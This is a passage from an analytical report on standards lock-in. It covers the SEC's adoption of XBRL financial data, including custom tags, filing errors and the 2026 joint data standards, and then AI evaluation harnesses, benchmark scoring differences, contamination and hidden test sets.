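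By August 1999 the five largest accounting firms and Microsoft had joined, according to Cover Pages, a website about XML standards. In its launch announcement, AICPA (2000) described XBRL as a free specification. XBRL International, a nonprofit consortium, took over its development, and software makers could use the specification without paying royalties.

XBRL was free to use, but it was not adopted quickly in the United States. Hoffman said in 2005 that software companies were waiting for signs of steady revenue before writing XBRL programs, and that the dictionaries needed more money than the AICPA and other members could keep providing. XBRL was "unsponsored" in Arthur's sense because it had no owner to pay for its early growth.

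Regulators drove the adoption of XBRL. From October 2005, American banks had to send their quarterly reports to their supervisors in the format, and about 8,200 institutions soon did. The SEC started a voluntary programme for listed companies the same year, but only a little over 100 joined. In 2006 the SEC hired XBRL US, the consortium's American branch, to write a fuller dictionary for American accounting rules.

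The SEC made XBRL compulsory in 2009. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth more than $5 billion had to start with reports for periods ending on or after 15 June of that year. Other large companies followed in 2010, and the rest in 2011. At first a company could tag each footnote as a single block of text, but after a year it had to tag every number in the footnotes separately.

Some critics of the plan saw no widespread demand for the data and asked the SEC to let the market decide. The SEC expected a mandate to create a network effect, with more filings leading to better and cheaper software. To make the change easy, it did not require companies to have their tags audited or senior officers to certify them, and it limited each company's legal liability for good-faith mistakes during the company's first two years. Auditing firms generally opposed compulsory checks too, and worried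 that readers would wrongly assume the firms had examined the tags.

### Letting companies invent their own tags

The SEC regarded the ability to add custom tags as one of XBRL's main benefits. American accounting rules give companies considerable freedom in how they present their results, and a company with an unusual business may need to report an item that no standard tag covers. Without custom tags, it would have to choose a misleading standard tag or put the item under "other". XBRL International's *Still too many Extensions?* (2017) argues that regulators who want complete financial statements have to accept some custom tags, though they should try to constrain them.

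People who commented on the SEC's plan in 2008 warned that custom tags could become so common that investors could not compare companies. They suggested that the SEC discourage these tags, or at least catalogue them. The SEC responded with a rule that a company may create a tag only if the dictionary has no appropriate one. It also expected the problem to shrink, because XBRL US would add common custom tags to the dictionary each year.

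In *Flex or Break?* (2011), Roger Debreceny and his co-authors checked how companies were applying the rule by examining the custom tags in a subset of filings from April 2009 to June 2010. They found that 40% of these tags were unnecessary because the dictionary already had an equivalent. Another 21% combined or split existing tags. Only 30% stood for new concepts, and many of those were variants of old ones. The companies were new to XBRL, so the study shows how the rule worked at its worst.

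The SEC's own figures cover a longer period. In the SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses of annual reports, the average share of custom tags fell from 20% in 2014 to 17% in 2019, then rose in 2020 to between 19% and 21%, depending on the type of company. The latest overall figures are 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024 (XBRL US, 2025). SEC staff changed what they counted after 2020, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, the yearly additions to the dictionary have clearly not made custom tags rare.

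Custom tags are especially common in footnotes. In 2019, foreign companies that used international accounting standards had a custom-tag rate of 19% in their main statements, but 42% when SEC staff included the footnotes (XBRL US, 2020).

These rates do not measure how many custom tags companies could have avoided. There is some evidence that some custom tags still result from carelessness. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* found that companies with weak internal controls were more likely to create custom tags, and that companies that used many of them were more likely to receive letters from the SEC questioning their filings. But complicated companies may have both weaker controls and more unusual items to report, so carelessness may not explain all of this link.

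A company may also have a reason to keep a bad tag. If it replaces a custom tag with a standard one, a program that follows the old tag will not connect the figure across years. The disruption is small, but thousands of companies would each have to bear it, mostly for the benefit of other people.

The commenters' warnings mean that the SEC could foresee the harm, which rules out second-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme. The choice was less clearly a third-degree error, since that would require a better option known at the time. A fixed dictionary would have made figures easier to compare but hidden some of what companies had to report.

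### Errors in the filings

*Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) used a simpler test. The dictionary records which figures should add up to which totals, so the researchers checked the sums in the first filings by about 400 large companies. A quarter of the filings had at least one wrong sum.

The main cause was confusion about debits and credits. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and costs of 60. It prints the costs in brackets to show that readers should subtract them. Software already subtracts numbers tagged as costs, so the company should enter 60. If it enters −60, the software subtracts a negative number and gets a profit of 160 instead of 40. A human reader would not notice the error, because the printed page is right.

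An early automated check by XBRL US found 18,695 errors in about 3,400 filings, or five to six per filing. The filings contained more than 1.6 million tagged facts, so only a little over 1% of the facts were wrong. Someone looking up one company's revenue will usually get the right number, but someone running a calculation on every company will constantly encounter errors.

The SEC had expected users to find mistakes and companies to correct them. In 2016, XBRL US and several service providers introduced a more systematic remedy, a set of shared rules that let companies test their files before submitting them. Nitchman (2016), *DQC Validation Rules Improve Accuracy*, reports that errors of the kinds these rules cover fell by 64% between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The rules also help only if companies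 use them. XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* reports that 34% of recent filings had at least one error, and that companies could easily have caught many of these errors with the same free rules.

### Whether anyone used the data

Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield of Columbia Business School were early supporters of tagged data. In *An Evaluation of the Current State and Future of XBRL*, they concluded that XBRL had promised more than it had delivered and might become obsolete for investors and analysts. They held a discussion with companies, analysts, regulators and software experts, then surveyed 25 investors and analysts. Fewer than 10%, or at most two people, used the SEC's XBRL data. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for all investors, but the reasons people gave are informative. They distrusted the data, found the dictionary complicated and unstable,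 and lacked tools that fitted into their usual work.

Users who found errors tended to return to the commercial data firms they had relied on before. Companies saw little sign that anyone was using their data and had no strong reason to improve it. The CFA Institute (2013), an association of investment professionals, observed that many companies treated XBRL purely as a compliance task and often added the tags after finishing the ordinary report. The SEC could require companies to supply the data, but the network effect it had hoped for depended on people using that data.

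In Columbia Business School's *SEC–Mandated XBRL Data at Risk of Being Irrelevant to Investors and Analysts* (2013), Harris and Morsfield wanted fewer errors and fewer unnecessary custom tags, and suggested stricter enforcement or compulsory audits to achieve this. They also thought technologists should take over XBRL's development from accountants and regulators.

Williams (2015) ran into the same difficulties while trying to predict companies' future earnings. The prediction model needed 70 accounting quantities, but too many were missing from the XBRL filings for a program to collect them automatically.

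CFA Institute's *Data and Technology* disputes the claim that nobody uses XBRL data. Commercial data firms can use XBRL to reduce their own costs, so an investor may depend on it without knowing. Researchers have also found uses that its designers did not plan. Rani Hoitash and Udi Hoitash counted the standard and custom tags in each filing to measure how complex a company's accounting was, and found that more complex filings tended to be of lower quality (Compliance Week).

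Tagging may even have changed what companies disclose. Blankespoor (2012) compared companies that had started detailed tagging with others that had not, before and after the requirement began. The first group put more numbers in their footnotes, although the rule did not require new disclosure. Blankespoor attributes this to companies disclosing more when investors can process the information more easily. If so, XBRL was influencing companies when Harris and Morsfield could find hardly any investors who used it directly.

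### Fixed dictionaries and anchored tags

The SEC had set itself an unusually hard task. ISG Research's *Full Use of XBRL Is Not Here Yet* (2012) notes that most other XBRL mandates served regulators, whereas the SEC's was meant for investors. A regulator collecting data for its own use can decide exactly which items it wants.

American banks all fill in the same items in their reports, so they don't need custom tags. After the change to XBRL, the share of bank reports that failed to meet all the filing requirements fell from 30% to zero, and the bank regulator's analysts could review 10% to 33% more banks. The SEC cited these results in support of its own mandate, but they are weak evidence for what XBRL would do for listed companies, because the banks' reports were already standardized and the new system checked each report before accepting it.

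The Netherlands also chose a fixed dictionary. Its government created a common set of tags for reports to several public bodies, and smaller companies had to use them without changes. The 2005 Journal of Accountancy interview gave projected savings of more than €350 million for Dutch businesses. A fixed dictionary suits small companies because their accounts are usually simple. It would suit a large international group less well, because the dictionary may have no tag for the group's most important news.

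European regulators later found a compromise for listed companies. A company may create a custom tag, but it generally has to anchor the tag to the closest standard tag with a wider meaning. For example, a company that creates a tag for streaming revenue must link it to the standard revenue tag. If a custom tag combines two standard items, the company links it to both of the narrower tags. A program that does not recognise the custom tag can follow the link and still make a rough comparison. XBRL International calls this a step forward for automated analysis.

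Anchoring would probably have helped with many of the custom tags in *Flex or Break?*, especially the 21% that combined or split existing ones. It helps less with the 40% that were unnecessary, because a company that overlooks the right tag may also anchor its own tag badly. Anchoring also identifies only the broader category, so an investor could learn that streaming revenue is part of revenue, but could not compare it with another company's streaming revenue unless both had defined it the same way.

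Anchoring links private tags to the common dictionary, and a shared format for AI test results could use the same method. A laboratory that invented its own measure of refusals could link it to a standard one.

### What inline XBRL repaired

For years, American companies had to file their financial statements twice, once as an ordinary document for people and once as an XBRL file for computers. The two could differ, for example if someone corrected a figure in the document but forgot to update the XBRL file, which few people looked at.

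In 2009 the SEC had kept a readable version alongside the tagged one because nearly everyone who commented wanted it. Most of them also asked the SEC to watch for technology that could combine the two. Inline XBRL does this by placing the tags inside the readable document, so people and programs take figures from the same place. The SEC decided in 2018 to require it and phased it in by company size from 2019 to 2021. Of the companies SEC staff analyzed, 1,330 of 2,716 used it for their 2019 annual reports, and 3,479 of 5,658 used it for fiscal 2020.

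The SEC could make this repair gradually because companies file new reports every quarter. Browser makers had the same advantage because certificates expire. Inline XBRL removed the second copy of each figure and the errors that came from keeping two copies. But a company can still put the wrong tag on a correct figure or create a tag it doesn't need. The share of custom tags rose in 2020, while inline XBRL was spreading.

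### The joint standards of 2026

American financial regulators still collect data in many formats. The Financial Data Transparency Act, which became law in December 2022, required nine federal agencies to agree on common standards. They published their final joint rule in June 2026, and it took effect on 1 October, according to KPMG's *Joint Data Standards*.

The joint rule changes no reporting requirements until each agency acts, so no company has to report anything differently yet (SEC, 2026). The agencies' own standards must take effect within two years of the joint rule, by about mid-2028, and must follow the joint standards only "to the extent feasible". Government finance officers had expected something stricter, and O'Donnell (2026) reports in *SEC establishes joint data standards as required under FDTA* that Emily Brock of their national association was "pleasantly surprised" to find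 no mandates in the rule.

The rule adopts the Legal Entity Identifier as the common identifier for companies and other legal entities. For data formats, it lists properties that agencies should seek where practicable. XBRL US (2026) summarises them: software can read and search the data, a machine-readable dictionary defines each item, and the format is non-proprietary or available under an open licence. XBRL can meet these conditions, but so can other formats.

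The agencies could not settle on a common identifier for securities such as shares and bonds. They had proposed the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI), which is free to use, but dropped it from the final rule (Natale and Malakian, 2026, *US regulators remove FIGI proposal from joint FDTA rules*). The established American identifier, CUSIP, belongs to the American Bankers Association, and many users have to pay for a licence. Such an identifier is much harder to displace than Mead's monopoly on EDGAR was, because trading systems and old records use it to refer to securities.

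A common rule for nine agencies could also reduce a problem that Harris raised when presenting the Columbia study. Harris warned in the slides, *XBRL and Interactive Data for Analysts and Investors*, that XBRL would become less and less relevant to investors if each regulator kept writing a dictionary for its own purposes. The joint rule requires agencies to define their data clearly, but two agencies can each do that and still define the same item differently.

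An early test is the SEC's proposed regulation for crypto assets, under which companies would report in a custom XML format. In October XBRL US (2026), which has an obvious interest in the outcome, asked the SEC to require XBRL instead, arguing that it would lower costs and fit the new law better. A custom XML format could be just as open as XBRL, but anyone comparing crypto companies with other companies would first have to work out which of its items matched the existing tags.

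## Measurements of how benchmarks and test software spread

Two scores on the same AI benchmark may not be comparable, often because the evaluators used different harnesses, the software that runs the tests. A study of whether AI evaluation is becoming locked in therefore has to look at this software as well as the benchmarks.

### The main harnesses

The nonprofit research group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval. *Language Model Evaluation Harness* lists hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, as users of the software. In September 2025, the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms recorded that lm-eval had 9,961 stars (bookmarks by other programmers) and 2,670 copies.

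HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026. Under CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers still fix faults when they have time, but they will not add new features or new results to HELM's leaderboards.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released Inspect in May 2024. Inspect can test agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors and lists METR, Apollo Research (another group that tests advanced models) and other government institutions among its users. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests, also name the US government's testing centre, CAISI, as a user in a funding appeal on Manifund's *Inspect Evals* page. UK AISI's *Changelog* shows that developers were still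 adding features to Inspect at the end of October 2026.

| Harness | Maintainer | Licence | Main known users | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | EleutherAI and volunteers | MIT (free) | Researchers, AI companies | Active |
| HELM | Stanford CRFM, now volunteers | Apache 2.0 (free) | Researchers | Maintenance only |
| Inspect | UK AISI | Open source | Government institutes, METR, Apollo | Active |
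| Vivaria | METR | Open source | METR | Winding down |
| OpenAI Evals (hosted) | OpenAI | Proprietary service | OpenAI's customers | Shutdown due 30 November |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy | Open source | Companies building AI products | Active |

Most of these lists of users come from the maintainers, who have an interest in looking popular. AI developers also run many tests on private software that outsiders cannot count.

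### One benchmark, three scores

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used lm-eval to run a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Readers noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face then ran several models through three versions of the test: the original from MMLU's creators, HELM's and lm-eval's. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the results, some of which are below as percentages.

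| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval (January 2023 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

LLaMA-65B scored almost eight points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code and about four points lower with lm-eval. No simple correction could have fixed this, because lm-eval lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones.

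The questions were the same, but the prompts around them differed slightly. HELM and lm-eval put the word "Question:" before each question, for example, and lm-eval left out an opening line that named the subject. The three programs also marked answers differently:

- **The original code** compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. A model could get the point even if it would rather have written something else entirely.
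- **HELM** required the model to produce the right letter. If the model's most likely next word was "Zygote", it got nothing.
- **lm-eval** compared the probabilities of the full answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it. Long answers are at a disadvantage here, since every extra word lowers the total probability, unless the program corrects for length.

Hugging Face did not vary the prompts and the marking separately, so its comparison can't show how much each contributed. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues later found, in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, that changing the order of the answer choices or the method of selecting an answer could move a model by up to eight places in a ranking.

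A volunteer fixed this discrepancy by rewriting lm-eval's version to match the original, and Hugging Face began running all the models again. The repair was fairly easy because the code was open and Hugging Face could still run the models. But Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) found that researchers were still reporting MMLU scores in ways that made them hard to compare. CRFM responded with a leaderboard that used uniform prompts and published every prompt and answer.

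### Agents and their scaffolds

Unlike a model answering exam questions, an agent needs a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools, passes back the results and determines when to stop. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) compares scaffolds for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The scaffold Claude Code was cheaper than CORE-Agent with both models, but accuracy was substantially higher with one model and lower with the other. On CocoaBench, another benchmark, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy with the scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw, though Codex was cheaper and faster.

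An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold. Evaluators can give every model the same scaffold, which may suit some models better than others, or look for the best scaffold for each model, which takes more work and gives results that depend on how thoroughly they search.

METR made a more controlled comparison when it moved from Vivaria to Inspect. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives estimates for five models on the same tasks in both harnesses:

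| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

These estimates are very uncertain, even where the gaps look large. For Sonnet 4.5 on Inspect, the confidence interval runs from 71 to 437 minutes. In a more sensitive task-by-task comparison, two of the five models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR suspects that these two responded better to Vivaria's scaffold and prompts. The difference almost disappeared when METR ran three of the models on its newer, larger set of tasks. For o3, the estimates were 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

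The harness mattered much less here than in the MMLU case. But one organisation ran both sides of the comparison and was trying to make them match, so this is probably close to the best agreement evaluators can expect. Two organisations that choose their scaffolds independently could easily differ by more.

### What it costs to change harness

Apollo Research gave up its own harness to adopt Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes a three-month trial. Apollo expected that converting its existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs, and it worried about losing control over design. For example, its own software was built to catch certain programming errors early, and Inspect was not. But Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used other software, and it expected Inspect's developers to build features that would have taken Apollo months to build.

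Apollo also hoped that other evaluators would settle on Inspect. Arthur's simplest model leaves out such expectations, which can help people stop waiting for one another to move, the problem that Farrell and Saloner described. Apollo switched without a guarantee that others would follow, partly because Inspect was useful to it anyway. METR later switched too, and its *Vivaria* page now recommends Inspect for new projects.

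The old results were the harder part for METR, which had time-horizon estimates for 33 models but made new ones for only 14. Some of the others were too far behind the best models to affect the trend, some had been withdrawn by their developers, and the oldest would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with the new ones to draw a trend from 2019 onwards.

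Withdrawn models make it harder to switch harnesses. An evaluator can convert a withdrawn model's old score into a new file format, but can't run the model in the new harness to see how it would have done. The longer evaluators wait to switch, the more of their old results they risk being unable to compare with new ones. METR kept this loss small by running some models in both harnesses and publishing the old and new data together.

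Neither organisation has published how much staff time or money its move took in total. Both moved from software with few outside users to software with many, so their moves show that evaluators can switch to a popular harness. Leaving one could be much harder, because an evaluator that left Inspect would lose easy access to its shared tests and to partners who already know the software.

### OpenAI and Promptfoo

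Promptfoo makes a free tool that companies use to check their AI products for security problems and other faults. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers use the tool each month and that its users include teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. They and OpenAI promised to keep the project open source.

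OpenAI then decided to close its own hosted testing service, OpenAI Evals. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing tests become read-only on 31 October 2026 and the service shuts down on 30 November. The page directs customers to Promptfoo. Customers who switch must replace tests they managed on a website with configuration files they keep themselves, and rewrite their marking rules in a new form. OpenAI warns in its migration guide that Promptfoo does not exactly reproduce the old service. One customer, cboisen, reported in *Deprecation notice* that they could not find the export button mentioned in the guide.

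The change may leave customers less dependent on OpenAI's servers, because they can run Promptfoo on their own computers. But it also means that an AI developer owns a popular tool for testing AI products, including products built on its competitors' models. Google has a similar conflict of interest as both a browser maker and a certificate authority. OpenAI could keep its promise and leave the licence unchanged while still neglecting features that rivals' customers need.

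Promptfoo's open licence limits this danger because unhappy users could copy the code and carry on without OpenAI, though they would still have to find people to maintain it. HELM's code is equally free to copy, but Stanford advises in its policy that users who need active support consider other harnesses.

### Who makes the influential tests

In 2021 Bernard Koch and three co-authors used data from the website Papers with Code to study which datasets machine-learning papers used. They found that more than half of the uses involved datasets from twelve institutions, and that papers within research areas were concentrating on fewer datasets over time.

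The 2025 study of evaluation hubs by Cebrian and colleagues looked at language-model benchmarks. It started with a registry of 248 and kept the 134 that had a public paper, code and data. Each benchmark received an influence score of

log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars),

which the researchers divided equally among its creators' institutions. The logarithm keeps famous benchmarks from dominating completely. Ignoring stars, a benchmark with 10,000 citations scores only about twice as much as one with 100.

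The top three institutions held nearly half of the influence. The leading one had about 31%, whereas the most prolific maker of AI models produced only 17% of the models in a companion dataset. Benchmark production was also concentrated by country. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of benchmarks, and the Gini coefficient was 0.889.

The general pattern is plausible, but the exact figures are less certain. Besides the Gini coefficients, the study reports a concentration index (the sum of squared shares) of 0.042 for institutions. One institution with a 31% share would alone bring that index to at least 0.096, so the two figures cannot describe the same distribution. In a separate check, dividing influence by a benchmark's age lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.675 to 0.578. Part of the apparent concentration therefore arises because older tests have had longer to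 collect citations. The registry also favours well-documented projects in English.

The study's central estimate was that concentration among benchmarks fell by about 14% a year, though the uncertainty was large enough to include no change. If early leaders were pulling ahead as they do in Arthur's model, their share should have risen.

Reported test results look more spread out. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 results and found that the 25 most common benchmarks accounted for barely a quarter of them. Their study tracks which tests people report, whereas the other study tracks who makes the tests. Their collection also depends on what volunteers chose to upload, so one large leaderboard of obscure tests could change the result.

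Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how concentration might arise. In their model, evaluators arrive one at a time, and each either creates a new benchmark or picks an existing one. Popular benchmarks attract more users, but heavy use makes a benchmark temporarily less attractive. One benchmark came to dominate when new ones almost never appeared, but the concentration index fell below 0.2 when new ones appeared more than about once in 10,000 arrivals. Above that rate, making evaluators more averse to overused benchmarks had little further effect.

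This suggests that making new tests easier to introduce increases variety more than criticising old ones does. The threshold is less reliable. It corresponds to about one new benchmark in each simulation of 10,000 arrivals, but an index below 0.2 requires more than five benchmarks in use, so the result must depend heavily on which benchmarks were there at the start. The model also omits harnesses, so it cannot be used to study what happens when a new test needs new software.

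### Popularity and quality

Citations, stars and downloads measure attention rather than use. Both critics and users cite a benchmark, and a programmer can star a harness without running it. Counting tests is also difficult. UK AISI says Inspect Evals has more than 200 evaluations, while Inspect Evals' *About the Register* reports over 120 evaluations containing more than 200 tasks.

Popular software can also contain serious mistakes. The May 2026 release of lm-eval fixed a long list of them (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026, *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*). In GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, the software had been deleting bracketed text from the answers, including mathematical expressions. In RACE, a reading test, it could drop the body of the question. A function meant to return the median of a set of scores returned an arbitrary score instead.

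Everyone who ran the faulty version of a test would have got the same kind of wrong result, so comparing results between laboratories would not have exposed the error. Because the code was open, outside contributors were able to find and fix many of these faults. But each repair makes new scores slightly less comparable with old ones.

Popular tests can have weak content even if their software works. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a 2025 review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

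Inspect Evals shows why maintainers struggle to guarantee quality. It used to take the code for every test into one central package, but as the collection grew, its maintainers could not sustain the work of checking all the code and keeping it compatible. Since 8 May 2026, authors have had to host new tests themselves, and the project only lists them. Most quality checks now inform users without blocking a submission. This makes tests easier to share, but a listing is now weaker evidence that a test is good.

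### Tests change faster than habits

People abandon benchmarks, including ones they helped make famous. Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard after a year (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*) because models were reaching the human baseline on MMLU and two others, and some newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions or something very similar. It retired the whole leaderboard in 2025, and HELM's leaderboards stopped taking new results a year later. Models had also surpassed humans on SuperGLUE, an older and well-known language test, after only eighteen months.

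*The Benchmark Trap* argues that people nevertheless come to treat benchmarks as "ground truths", mistaking a score for the thing it was supposed to estimate. Its example is RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how often a model produces hateful or abusive text. An outside service, Perspective API, scores the answers, and the combination became a standard part of larger collections of safety tests despite known biases. The service is about to close. The prompts will still be available, but evaluators will need another way to score the answers, and the new scores may not match the old ones.

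A benchmark can depend on a component its users seldom think about, and its method can stay the same while its name and questions change. MMLU's harder successor, MMLU-Pro, is still a multiple-choice exam, and lm-eval still shows the model solved examples first. Hugging Face explained in 2023 that such examples kept early models from answering with something other than one of the four options. Models trained to follow instructions need that help less. In the May 2026 release, lm-eval's developers had to fix how it presented these examples to chat models.

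Developers have also stopped fully supporting four harnesses within a few years: Vivaria, HELM, OpenAI Evals and Apollo's own framework. Habits that pass from one harness to the next, such as reducing a test to a single accuracy figure, seem to last longer than any one program or benchmark, but the evidence for this consists of examples. A proper test would track many benchmarks, harnesses and scoring methods from their first release and compare how long each kind lasted.

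Rising costs could slow the turnover of tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a question separates the best AI systems as

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best systems, and z measures how much the question has already been exposed to developers or their models, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. Questions that all or none of the leading systems can answer therefore contribute very little, and a completely leaked question contributes nothing. As c rises, a test needs harder questions to stay useful.

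Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing such questions rises faster and faster because few people have the expertise. They add that whoever pays for a good test captures only part of its benefit, so private companies will spend too little. If they are right, evaluators could keep using worn-out tests because nobody will pay for better ones. This kind of lock-in can occur without a network effect.

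The argument about underinvestment is standard economics and fairly convincing. The cost assumption is more doubtful. Esposito and Zhang support it with data on expert workers from micro1, a company with a commercial interest in the scarcity of experts. Some tasks are also hard to solve but easy to check, such as writing a computer-verified proof or making a program run faster, and evaluators may be able to create such tasks without an expert writing every answer.

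### Every Eval Ever as a converter

*Every Eval Ever* is a shared format for AI test results and a public collection of them. Its developers wrote converters for HELM, lm-eval and Inspect, and volunteers have added others. By 4 May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results from 31 formats.

Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and how to read the score, including whether higher is better. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. The collection keeps LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 as two valid records, along with the reason they differ.

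Such labels can make a misleading comparison useful. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction error and N is the number of units in the text. Some programs count words and others count tokens, which are the words and word fragments that models process. Batzner and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. The total error is the same in both cases, so the text must have ln 8.79 / ln 5.47, or about 1.28, tokens per word. Someone who knows that ratio and which unit each program used can convert one score into the other exactly.

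The individual answers can reveal faults that an average would hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the answers with Stanford's published records. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, the Pythia model's official answers were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low but positive scores.

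Most records are much less complete. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of results include the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% include the platform that ran the model. When every result is counted equally, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of them. Converters cannot recover details that nobody recorded. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the first joint guidance from government testing institutes, which addresses settings of this kind but is voluntary.

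The format accepts incomplete records because a strict format would have excluded most existing results. The SEC faced a similar choice with XBRL and also put ease of adoption first. *Every Eval Ever* has an equivalent of XBRL's custom tags, a field called "additional details" for anything the standard fields don't cover. If contributors put the same information there under different names, it will be hard to compare automatically.

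The rules for adding a standard field could also favour current reporting habits. At least one existing harness or published result must already report the information, so a measure that nobody has yet reported does not qualify. Most contributors must also consider the information necessary for understanding or reusing the score, and others must be likely to report it in future. The developers can add fields in later versions, and about 150 researchers gave feedback on the design, but a small group of core maintainers makes the final decision when people disagree.

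## Studies of open and withheld tests

Anyone can check the questions, answers and marking of a published test, but developers can also train their models on it. Scores then rise more than ability does. Many evaluators therefore keep some or all of a test secret, and outsiders have to trust whoever holds it.

### What contamination does to scores

Contamination means that a model has already seen test material, or finds it during the test, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. It often happens by accident, when somebody posts the questions online, a developer collects web pages for training, and the model memorises some of the answers.

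*CleanScore* (Opoku, 2026) measured the effect by including some of the questions in the training data of four models and leaving others out, repeating the training four times per model. On average, the models gained 25 percentage points more on the leaked questions than on the others. On reworded versions of the leaked questions, which the models had never seen, the gain was still 19 points.

Auditors often check for contamination by rewording questions and seeing whether scores fall. Here they would have seen a drop of only about six points and missed roughly three-quarters of the effect. A model that has memorised an answer can often still give it when the wording changes, so an uncontaminated test needs new questions.

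Two recent benchmarks show no sign that public questions inflate scores. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 hidden ones. The 28 models tested averaged 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the hidden ones. On *GIM* (2026), a test of mixed reasoning skills, ability estimates from public and private questions correlated at 0.97 across 47 model configurations. But both benchmarks were new, so developers had had little time to train on the public questions. If the public questions were harder, that could also hide a small gain from training on them, and *AusClinBench* states that its comparison is not a test for contamination.

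A contaminated test may still rank models correctly, according to *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026). Such a test may help a customer choosing between two models, but not a regulator who needs to know whether a model meets a fixed standard.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and argues that keeping a test set private prevents only one of them. Another kind arises during the test run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out in advance. The categories are hard to apply, however, and two outside coders who used the study's manual agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on most items.

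### A simulated market with hidden tests

In October 2026, Dave and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, used a computer simulation to compare AI's development with the same benchmarks public in one version and hidden in another, since this comparison can't be made with real history. The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a media outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers.

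Each of the 40 rounds represents about a month. The companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes their scores. The media then report on scores and accidents, and customers, the regulator and funders respond. Language models made the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders in ten runs of each main setting, and simple rules made them in another 50.

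In the simulation, each company has a level of ability in six areas (reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work). A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random noise, and companies have to guess the weights from their results. Customer satisfaction is also a weighted average of the abilities, but with different weights. The simulation tracks each benchmark's published score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most resemble what it measures. If the difference is positive, the score overstates those customers' satisfaction.

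When language models made the decisions, hiding all 13 benchmarks instead of publishing them narrowed the gap on ten. In every run, it widened the gap on the other three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning).

The simulation assumes that a hidden test measures a slightly different mix of abilities from its public version. Apart from noise, the resulting change in a company's score is

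c · (w_hidden − w_public),

where c is the list of the company's abilities and the two w's are the lists of weights. The dot means multiplying each ability by its change in weight and adding up the results.

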